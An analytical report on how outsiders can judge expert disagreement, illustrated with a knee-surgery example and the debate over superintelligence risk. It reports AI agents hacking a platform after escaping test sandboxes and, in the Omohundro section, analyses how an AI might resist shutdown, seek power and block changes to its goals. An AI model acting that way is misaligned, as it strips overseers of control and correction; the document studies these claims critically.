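# When a Flawed Argument on One Side Can Settle a Disagreement Between Experts

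## When experts disagree: choosing a side or weighing both

Experts sometimes reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders still have to decide what to believe. Philosophers study this as a problem about knowledge and trust. Risk analysts face it whenever they need one probability and the specialists they consult give them several. An outsider can respond in two broad ways. The first is to examine each group's reasons, find that one group reasons badly, and side with the other group. The second is to give weight to both groups and form a belief that reflects their disagreement.

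Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) describe this choice in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. Experts disagree about whether anyone will build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than humans across a wide range of domains, and about when, with what design and to what effect. The paper contrasts this with climate change, where broad agreement on the basics at least gives decision makers a direction. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy write that an observer can sometimes pick a side, when the other sides "clearly have flawed arguments that are not worth giving any credence to". But they add that in many cases several sides have plausible arguments, and a thoughtful observer may want to form a belief that somehow takes the divergent opinions into account.

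The rest of their paper is about the second option. They take two longstanding thinkers about AI, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, judge that the arguments of both deserve significant credence, and build a numerical model that lets an observer weight them. They give the first option only one sentence, and don't say how bad a flaw has to be before an argument is "clearly" flawed and deserves no weight, or who has to be able to see the flaw. Deciding this is most of the difficulty, because people in a dispute very often feel that the other side's arguments are clearly flawed. What would justify an observer in calling an argument clearly flawed?

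### Two doctors and a knee

Suppose a patient has a painful knee. One doctor recommends surgery because a scan shows torn cartilage, and she says such tears do not heal on their own. A second doctor recommends exercise. He says many people have such tears and feel no pain, so the tear may not be causing the pain.

Each doctor wants the patient to accept a conclusion, such as "surgery is the right treatment." The statements offered in support are premises, and the step from premises to conclusion is an inference. The surgeon's two premises may both be true, but her inference also depends on an unstated assumption, that the tear causes the pain, which her colleague challenges.

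The patient is the observer, the person who must decide what to believe when experts disagree. An observer may be a layperson or an expert in another field, such as a heart specialist with a bad knee. The patient's credence is his degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If he is fairly confident that surgery would help, his credence might be 0.7. He dismisses a doctor if he gives her position no weight on account of her arguments, and discounts her if he gives it reduced weight.

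For most purposes, an expert is someone with far more knowledge of a subject, and skill in applying it, than most people. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines a stronger sense, in which an expert must have a large stock of true beliefs about the domain and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it, not just fewer false beliefs than other people. If two doctors differ sharply on the main questions of their field and one of them is largely wrong, that doctor is not an expert in the strong sense, and the patient cannot tell which of them is the expert without already knowing who is right. Goldman therefore speaks of "putative experts". He also allows a weaker sense that covers anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and the state of opinion, and in that sense both doctors may qualify.

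Goldman separates the patient's problem from the one that a third knee surgeon would face. The surgeon has opinions of her own about knees and can use them to judge her colleagues. The patient either has no such opinions or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Goldman calls these the expert/expert problem and the novice/two-expert problem, and he compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether anything similar is available when the experts report reasoning and not sights. He names five possible sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

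- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Baum and colleagues' first option, picking a side because the other side's arguments are flawed, relies on the first of these. That first one is also the hardest for a novice to use, because most of the premises come from within the specialist field. Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect ways around this. An observer uses the other four when he cannot judge the arguments, and each has a weakness that matters later.

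Agreement between experts counts for less than it seems to. Goldman argues that an extra expert's agreement matters only to the extent that he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a third doctor also recommends surgery. If, to use illustrative figures, he would agree with the first doctor 80% of the time whether or not surgery is right, his agreement should not change the patient's credence. If he would agree 80% of the time when surgery is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds in favour of surgery. A guru's thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion if they would agree with him whether or not he was right. Credentials have a related problem, because examiners tend to certify people who share their own methods and basic beliefs.

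Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records are perhaps the novice's best source of evidence. A layperson cannot predict an eclipse but can check on the day whether the astronomer was right. Likewise, the patient can ask how well the surgeon's earlier patients are walking. This works only where outsiders can eventually see the answers.

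### The dispute over superintelligence

The alarmed side claims, roughly, that companies are on course to build AI systems smarter than people, that nobody knows how to reliably give such systems good goals, and that people could permanently lose control of them or die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Many more people hold a weaker version, that the chance of such an outcome is large enough to demand serious precautions.

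Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, are both alarmed. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Other sources give different figures for Hinton. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his estimate as 10–20%, and also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess. Yudkowsky and Soares put his "independent personal assessment" above 50% in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word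 "independent" may explain part of the gap, because someone can hold one figure based on his own reading of the evidence and a lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree.

LeCun told *Fortune* that he is not at all worried about AI causing human extinction (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. In Seoul on 12 October, he argued more generally that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually across many fields (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026,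 *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Others see more risk. According to Axios, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and Roman Yampolskiy, the third author of the 2017 paper, puts it at 99.99%.

These are prominent people whom journalists chose to quote, and surveys give a better idea of the field. When reading the surveys, it helps to separate when very capable AI will arrive from how dangerous it will be. Someone can expect it soon without thinking it dangerous, or think it deadly but fifty years away.

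The research group AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues, using 19,874 addresses, heard back from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 answers. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier. But when AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Differences in definition and wording may explain some of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts has no clear explanation for its size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert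 surveys.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) when a commercial system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expects it in 2050 if so. The median superforecaster says 2047. The medians don't show how far apart the panellists are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts and found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty the other half.

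AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The spread is more informative than either figure. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a newsletter essay, that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Some answered 100%. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to.

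The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a different event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The second figure doesn't confirm AI Impacts' 10%, which isn't conditional on rapid progress and includes outcomes in which humanity survives without power. Looser definitions give more alarming figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, the 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030.

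The widest gap comes from a project that deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a factor of more than 160. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

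An observer who hopes to settle this without assessing the arguments will not get far with Goldman's other four sources. Credentials cancel out, since two winners of one Turing Award are alarmed and the third is dismissive. Agreement is hard to count because experts' views may not be independent. Jordan says that young employees of the AI companies are surrounded by talk of doom. If he is right, each additional worried employee adds less than an independent voice would, and the same discount would apply to any close circle of sceptics. Both sides also have interests that could bias them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of a recent interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. LeCun has founded a company on a rival approach to AI and says that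 he fears regulation that entrenches the dominant firms more than he fears extinction.

Track records help a little in judging forecasts of timing. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours. That is some reason to think that the panel's median expert tends to underestimate the speed of progress. It helps very little in judging forecasts of danger, because no one has yet built a superintelligence, so no forecaster has a record of being right about what one does.

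That leaves observers to judge the arguments, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. On If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they tell readers to assess both sides for themselves and say that the quality of argument "mostly speaks for itself". They think their own side has the better arguments and that eminent critics dismiss the worries without much of a counterargument. LeCun, who does offer counterarguments, calls Amodei completely deluded. Each camp is in effect taking Baum and colleagues' first option against the other, so an observer who relied on the participants' own sense of what is clear would have to dismiss both.

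## What counts as a flaw in an argument, and which flaws are fatal

People can mean very different things when they call an argument flawed, and some flaws barely weaken it. The surgeon who recommended operating on the painful knee could go wrong in at least six ways.

- She uses a false premise. She says that the scan shows a tear, but the scan belongs to another patient.
- She uses an unsupported premise. She says that such tears never heal on their own and has no evidence for it, though she may be right.
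- She takes an invalid step, so her conclusion would not follow even if her premises were true. She reasons that most of her patients improve after surgery and that surgery must therefore be what helps them, but they might have improved anyway.
- She uses a word in two senses. She says that the knee looks abnormal and that abnormal knees need treatment, but "abnormal" first means unusual and then means unhealthy.
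- She draws a conclusion stronger than her premises allow. She knows that surgery helps some patients with tears, and concludes that it will help this one.
- She relies on a hidden assumption, such as that the tear causes the pain.

These kinds of flaw overlap. If the surgeon adds the premise that few of her patients would have improved without surgery, her invalid step becomes reasonable, but the new premise needs evidence. For an observer, finding the exact statement that one expert accepts and the other rejects matters more than how the flaw is labeled.

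### Gaps that an expert fills by judgement

A missing step is not always a flaw. A surgeon who has examined thousands of knees may be able to tell that a particular tear is causing a patient's pain, even if she can't state a rule that others could use. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find that many AI experts also use their judgement to bridge gaps in their predictions, where premises are open to dispute or deductions are not rigorous. They don't think relying on judgement makes a prediction unreliable, because in such a difficult field trained judgement may be the best tool available. Non-experts cannot easily develop a feel for the field, so they should not confidently reject expert judgement out of hand.

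Armstrong and colleagues don't extend this allowance to people outside the field. Non-experts may have good arguments, but they have no training that could make up for a weak premise or a faulty step, so their arguments are only as good as what they have written down. The same goes for a famous physicist or chief executive who talks about AI without having worked on it.

How much credit a gap deserves depends on how good the expert's judgement is likely to be, and research on expert performance suggests that this depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. A surgeon sees whether her patients walk again, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets almost no correction. In a collection of 95 dated predictions made between 1950 and 2012, Armstrong and colleagues found that experts'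 dates were spread about as widely as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, leaving out dates after 2100. So I would not treat a gap in a forecast about AI as generously as a gap in a diagnosis. An observer can reasonably ask the expert which judgement she is relying on, and how she would have found out by now if it were bad.

### Two tests for a fatal flaw

Whether a flaw is fatal depends on whether the argument needs the flawed part and whether its defenders can repair it.

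A premise is essential if the argument gives its conclusion no support without it. The observer can check this by crossing the premise out. If the surgeon gets the patient's age wrong but doesn't rely on it, her argument is unaffected. If the observer crosses out the assumption that the torn cartilage causes the knee pain, the remaining premises don't connect the tear to the pain, so they don't support operating. Losing a premise can also weaken an argument without removing all its support, as when a surgeon has three separate reasons to operate and one of them is wrong.

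Defenders repair an argument when they replace the flawed part and keep the conclusion. The surgeon can do this if an examination shows that the pain does come from the tear, but not if it shows that the pain comes from the hip. She might then retreat from "surgery is the right treatment" to "surgery may help if exercise fails", but that would replace her conclusion with a weaker one. The observer therefore has to decide which conclusion he is judging before he starts. Otherwise a defender can switch to a modest claim when challenged and return to the bold one afterwards, and a critic can refute the bold claim and say he has refuted the modest one too.

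The repair test is the harder one to apply, because an observer who can't think of a repair has not shown that none exists. He has better evidence that the flaw is fatal if capable defenders have known about the objection for years and still can't answer it without giving up the conclusion.

Neither test depends on the kind of flaw. A false premise can be harmless because the conclusion doesn't depend on it, and a hidden assumption can be true. But one ambiguous word can be fatal if no single meaning makes all the premises true.

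### Methods for finding the weak point

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to assess predictions about AI, not to decide whom to dismiss, but three of their methods help with both tests.

Armstrong and colleagues begin by extracting a claim that could turn out to be false. Sometimes this only requires clearing up an ambiguity. If someone predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, a reader has to work out what would count as one. At other times the author seems to predict nothing. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him answer in Chinese without knowing any Chinese, and he argued that a computer running such a program would not understand Chinese either. Searle put no limit on what such a computer could do, but Armstrong and colleagues extract predictions from the intuitions behind his argument. One concerns the AI researchers of his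 day, who gave their programs' symbols labels such as "block" and "pick up" and credited the programs with understanding. The prediction is that these researchers were wrong about the understanding and would not succeed with that approach. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this prediction came true.

A critic who extracts a claim from someone's argument can cheat by exaggerating it. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's satirical advice on winning arguments, which begins with stretching the opponent's claim as far as possible while keeping one's own narrow. They tell the reader to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim, and to judge whether it is true later. They accept that the author may reject the extracted claim, and don't think this is necessarily a problem.

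Next they look for hidden assumptions, including ones that the author never consciously held. Competing experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other, and listeners then choose by taste or by which speaker they admire. Finding the hidden assumption narrows the dispute to one statement and makes it clearer which experts know anything about it. Armstrong and colleagues found little published guidance on how to do this and call it more an art than a science. One practical way is to imagine a sensible person who accepts every stated premise but still rejects the conclusion, and to work out what that person must believe. The argument assumes that this belief is false.

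Armstrong and colleagues' third method is for forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining its cause. In what they call a counterfactual resiliency check, one imagines that history had gone a little differently and asks whether the pattern would still have held. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the timing of past revolutions, including hunting, farming and industry, can be used to predict the next one. Armstrong and colleagues reply that climate or geography could have delayed farming, that the ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, and that Europe might have lacked large coal reserves. So either the usual understanding of history is wrong or the pattern depends heavily on accidents. Moore's law, the regular exponential growth in computing power, holds up much better under this check. As long as technological civilisation survived, it is hard to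 think of a small change that would have broken the trend, except perhaps the absence of free markets.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" fails the check as a general law but passes it when limited to recent computing, where he is an expert. The general law is supposed to explain the pace of both biological evolution and technology. But meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by many millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have held back technology. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law is almost certainly wrong as science. Kurzweil's record in computing is also fairly good. Nine volunteers assessed the predictions for 2009 that he made in 1999, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

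A flaw found by this check may not be fatal, because a pattern that would have failed in some other history may still continue in this one. For example, a patient's steady recovery would have stopped if he had fallen downstairs last week, but he didn't fall. The check usually reveals an assumption that the conditions behind the pattern will last, and the forecaster can try to support that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues describe the method as new and say that its purpose is to locate disagreements, not to rule models out.

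### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, tried to prove that minds are not machines, using Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems in mathematical logic. A formal system consists of fixed starting statements and fixed rules for deriving others. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system could prove the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, and since that is what the formula means, the formula is true.

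Lucas then argues as follows:

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, there is therefore a true formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The problem is in the third line. Gödel's formula is certain to be true only if the system is consistent. If my mind is a machine, I have to know that I am consistent before I can see that my own formula is true, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas reports a related objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that people may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, including Gödel's, so the mind could do nothing that the machine could not.

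Lucas answers that people's inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, since people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it and do not go on to believe everything. He also thinks that we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the replies. The contradiction may lie too deep for anyone to have noticed it, or people may reason by a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. We may also be inconsistent even if we have to assume otherwise.

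Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, pointed out that one has to understand a system very well to construct its Gödel formula. If the mind is a machine too complicated for us to understand that well, we may never find its formula. It would then follow only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does and we can't comprehend its specification. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help with the search.

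Lucas's argument needs the premise that we can see the truth of our own formula, because without it he has no example of something minds can do and machines can't. The repairs available after more than sixty years either assume something close to what he needed to show or leave only the either/or. Lucas kept defending his argument, but I think the flaw is fatal to it as a proof that minds are not machines, though it leaves open whether they are.

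Lucas's argument has a different weakness if someone uses it to argue that powerful AI is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues describe Lucas as arguing that AI is impossible, and say he implicitly assumes that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal reasoner that knows every consequence of its rules than like a human being. They extract a much weaker claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. But in 1961 Lucas granted that a machine might outdo the mind in nearly all respects, and called the question that defeats the machine a "rather niggling, even trivial" one. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might have a mind of its own, though he would then no longer call it a machine. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) describes his aim as showing that minds are not Turing machines, the standard mathematical model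 of a computer. So even a flawless version of his argument would not show that nobody can build a dangerous AI.

### "No free lunch" and universal intelligence

The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued against universal intelligence from the "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, no learner beats any other on examples it has not seen when results are averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Suppose a learner is told whether each of two emails is spam and has to classify a third. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the third email is spam in half of the cases, whatever the first two were, so a clever strategy and a stupid one will both be right 50% of the time.

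Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) conclude in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* that general intelligence does not exist, because every learner has blind spots where another, possibly simpler, learner does better. This follows if "general" means best at everything.

Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, argues that a universal intelligence is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues work out what this claim implies in practice and find that it barely constrains the future, though it can sound as if it rules out AI altogether. It doesn't forbid an algorithm that outperforms every human in every situation that any human will ever meet. Edmonds never thought it did, and the same work outlines how to build a machine that could pass an extended Turing test by letting it learn within human society.

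The theorems also have a hidden assumption, that all possible problems are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how unrealistic this is. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. For strings of $n$ binary digits chosen uniformly at random,

$$P(K(x) \le n-k) \le 2^{1-k},$$

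where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$. With $k = 21$, at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 digits or more. Almost all the problems in the theorem's average are therefore noise, from which no one could learn anything. Real data are highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues even fed tables on airline delays and advertising clicks into networks designed for images, and the networks still learned from them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes as far as calling the equal-likelihood assumption absurd for real situations.

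The argument was still in use in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he calls a system "general" if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

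This is an accusation of using one word in two senses, which LeCun and his co-authors have answered. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), their paper, distinguishes the two meanings and argues that humans are general in neither sense, because with finite time and memory we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They use "no free lunch" to reject definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. They propose instead to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans can't.

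That goal comes close to what this report means by superintelligence, so one can accept everything Goldfeder and colleagues say about the word "general" and still worry about such a system. The theorem does not damage Edmonds's own conclusion about universal intelligence. But an argument that uses it to conclude that superintelligence is impossible is fatally flawed, because the theorem is about all possible problems and superintelligence requires only a wide range of abilities. Edmonds could instead argue that limited computing power makes specialised systems better in practice, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue for something like this. But that is an empirical claim, and Goldblum and colleagues give evidence against it, noting that a few general designs have replaced many specialised ones.

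### Omohundro's "AI drives"

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain drives that nobody had programmed into them. One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It will play better if it improves itself, avoids being switched off and acquires more computing power, so it has a reason to do all three, and to stop people from changing its goal.

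Armstrong and colleagues distinguish a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that an ordinary AI design could end up with such drives. They think Omohundro's paper gives strong evidence for this, because each step helps the system towards its goal. The strong claim is that AIs very probably would end up with them, which depends on several more assumptions.

One is about utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem which implies that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern is open to exploitation: others can predictably take things from it and give it nothing in return. Omohundro infers that AIs will turn themselves into maximisers. Armstrong and colleagues give four reasons why they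 might not:

- Calculating the expected utility of every action is too expensive, so a real agent gets only part of the benefit.
- An agent that does not fully understand its own values might lose some of them for good by writing them down as a function.
- An agent that others could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, as most people do.
- Agents in a group might agree not to become maximisers, for the sake of cohesion.

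Omohundro's argument has another problem even if AIs do become maximisers. Any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough, so we can predict little about what an agent will do from the fact that it is a maximiser. To predict that it will ruthlessly acquire resources, Omohundro also has to assume that its goals are fairly simple and that the drives are strong enough to override everything else.

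Armstrong and colleagues also use humans as a counterexample. Many people show little interest in becoming more rational, and many turn down powerful careers. I find this less convincing. Someone who gives up a career for a quieter life may simply be getting more of what he values. Humans also have short lives and learn slowly, so self-improvement takes them more time and effort than it might take a machine.

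None of these flaws is fatal in the way the consistency problem is for Lucas. Evidence that advanced AIs will have simple goals or face heavy competition would restore the strong claim. Without it, the flaws weaken the conclusion from "would" to "could". Armstrong and colleagues therefore rate Omohundro's argument much higher as a warning than as a prediction. They add that it may be useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can then explain how and why their own system would behave differently. The weaker conclusion may be enough to justify precautions, but it doesn't support near-certainty of disaster.

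### A flaw in one argument is not a flaw in a side

The members of a side share a conclusion, but they often have several arguments for it or disagree about which is best. Many people who are alarmed about AI never relied on the strong version of Omohundro's argument, and others need only the weak version, so refuting the strong version would not refute their case. Likewise, refuting the "no free lunch" argument would not refute LeCun's separate claim that progress comes too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

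This makes it tempting to refute the worst argument or the least careful spokesman on the other side and then treat the whole side as refuted. Unlike a straw man, which attacks something nobody said, this tactic uses a genuine quotation, and the refutation may be good. The only invalid step is the last one, from "this argument for the conclusion fails" to "they have no good argument for it".

Armstrong and colleagues think a long run of bad arguments can count against a side to some extent. They report that critics often propose easy ways to dispose of the danger from AI, sometimes in question sessions at conferences, and that the people who warn of the danger have found a flaw every time. They do not treat this as proof of the danger, but they infer that the next easy-looking solution is probably wrong too, and that others should scrutinise it before anyone accepts it. That seems right,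 but the sample is a poor guide to the critics' best work, since people speaking from the floor at a conference have had little time to think. Armstrong and colleagues were not entirely neutral either. MIRI's *New Paper* states that Sotala contributed to the article as a researcher at the institute, which Yudkowsky, one of those giving the warnings, co-founded.

The alternative is to reconstruct the strongest version of a side's argument, which many people call steelmanning, and to look for flaws in that. An observer could go about it like this:

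1. State the disputed conclusion precisely enough that both sides agree that this is what they disagree about.
2. Collect arguments from the side's most careful written work, including its replies to critics, and not only from interviews.
3. Ask informed members which premise would change their minds if it turned out to be false. If they would keep the conclusion without an argument, their belief does not rest on it.
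4. Write out the premises and steps of the arguments that remain, add the hidden assumptions, and replace careless wording with the most reasonable version.
5. Show the result to several members and ask whether they accept it as their argument. If they divide into groups, reconstruct an argument for each group.
6. Apply the two tests, tell the members about any flaw that seems fatal, and test their repair too.

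An observer who cannot reach the members can do much of this from their published replies. The Lucas case shows why their acceptance matters. Lucas would have rejected the statement that AI is impossible. That may not matter much to someone who only wants a testable prediction, as Armstrong and colleagues did, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to dismiss Lucas, because refuting a claim he didn't make doesn't affect his own argument.

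One objection is that a generous reconstruction may credit experts with reasons they never had. Suppose the surgeon recommends a knee operation because she has misread the scan, and the patient, through his own reading, finds a good reason for surgery that never occurred to her. He now has some reason to have the operation, but her recommendation adds nothing to it, since she would have made the same recommendation even if the good reason did not exist. He would be wrong to count her opinion as further support for surgery.

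I think the objection is correct, and that the observer should keep two judgements separate. To judge whether the conclusion is true, he should use the strongest argument he can find, whoever thought of it. But to judge how far to trust the experts' opinion, he needs the reasons that led them to it, including any trained judgement they can't fully put into words. Armstrong and colleagues respect this distinction when they reconstruct the reasoning behind the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, an early research plan for AI. They say they are pointing out what could explain the organisers' confidence, not claiming to know what the organisers thought.

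Asking the members does not completely solve the problem, because people may accept a better argument than the one they started with. It helps to compare their answer with what they wrote before anyone offered them the better argument. Armstrong and colleagues treat old predictions similarly, going by the original text and ignoring the author's later clarifications.

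## How far a flaw in the argument lowers the probability of the conclusion

A patient who finds a fatal flaw in his surgeon's argument still doesn't know whether surgery would help him, because people often give bad arguments for true claims. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Columbus found land, although the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley said in his *Anniversary Address of the President 1869* that most of Columbus's reasons for expecting new land were "insufficient or erroneous".

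A flaw takes away the support the argument gave the conclusion. How far the observer's credence should then fall depends on what else supports it.

### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific reports that put a very low probability on some catastrophe. They point out that a report's figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. Nobody can be certain that it is, so a reader also has to consider how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. The same reasoning works for any conclusion. If $C$ means that the conclusion is true and $S$ means that the argument for it is sound, then

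$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S).$$

$P(C \mid S)$ is the probability of the conclusion if the argument is sound, and it equals 1 when the premises guarantee the conclusion. $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ is the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument is not sound.

Suppose a patient is 80% sure that his surgeon's argument for surgery is sound. He then finds what looks like a fatal flaw and lowers this to 5%, which allows for the chance that he has misunderstood her or that she can repair the argument. If surgery would still have a 30% chance of being right without her argument, his confidence in surgery falls from 86% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) to about 34% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3). A second patient finds the same flaw and lowers his confidence in the argument by the same amount, but for him surgery would have only a 5% chance of being right without it.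 His confidence in surgery falls from 81% to about 10%.

| Probability that the argument is sound | Credence of the first patient (0.3 without the argument) | Credence of the second patient (0.05 without the argument) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The two patients start with almost the same probability that surgery is right for them. After the flaw is found, the second patient can be fairly confident that surgery is wrong for him. That settles his question for most purposes, though even a 10% chance that surgery is right can matter if enough depends on it. The first patient's question is still open, because a one-in-three chance is too high to dismiss.

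The fall in credence equals the fall in $P(S)$ multiplied by the difference between $P(C \mid S)$ and $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$. A flaw therefore lowers credence less when the argument, even if sound, would make its conclusion only probable rather than certain. If a sound argument would have given the first patient a credence of 0.7 that surgery was right, the same flaw would lower his credence from 0.62 to 0.32.

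Ord and colleagues say that $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. To estimate it, the patient has to ask what he would believe if he had never heard the surgeon's argument but knew everything else he knows, such as how often surgery helps people with knees like his. His estimate also depends on the kind of flaw. If the surgeon merely lacks evidence that the torn cartilage causes the pain, the patient can go back to the success rate for similar patients. If an examination shows that the pain comes from his hip, that is also evidence against knee surgery, and his estimate should be well below that rate.

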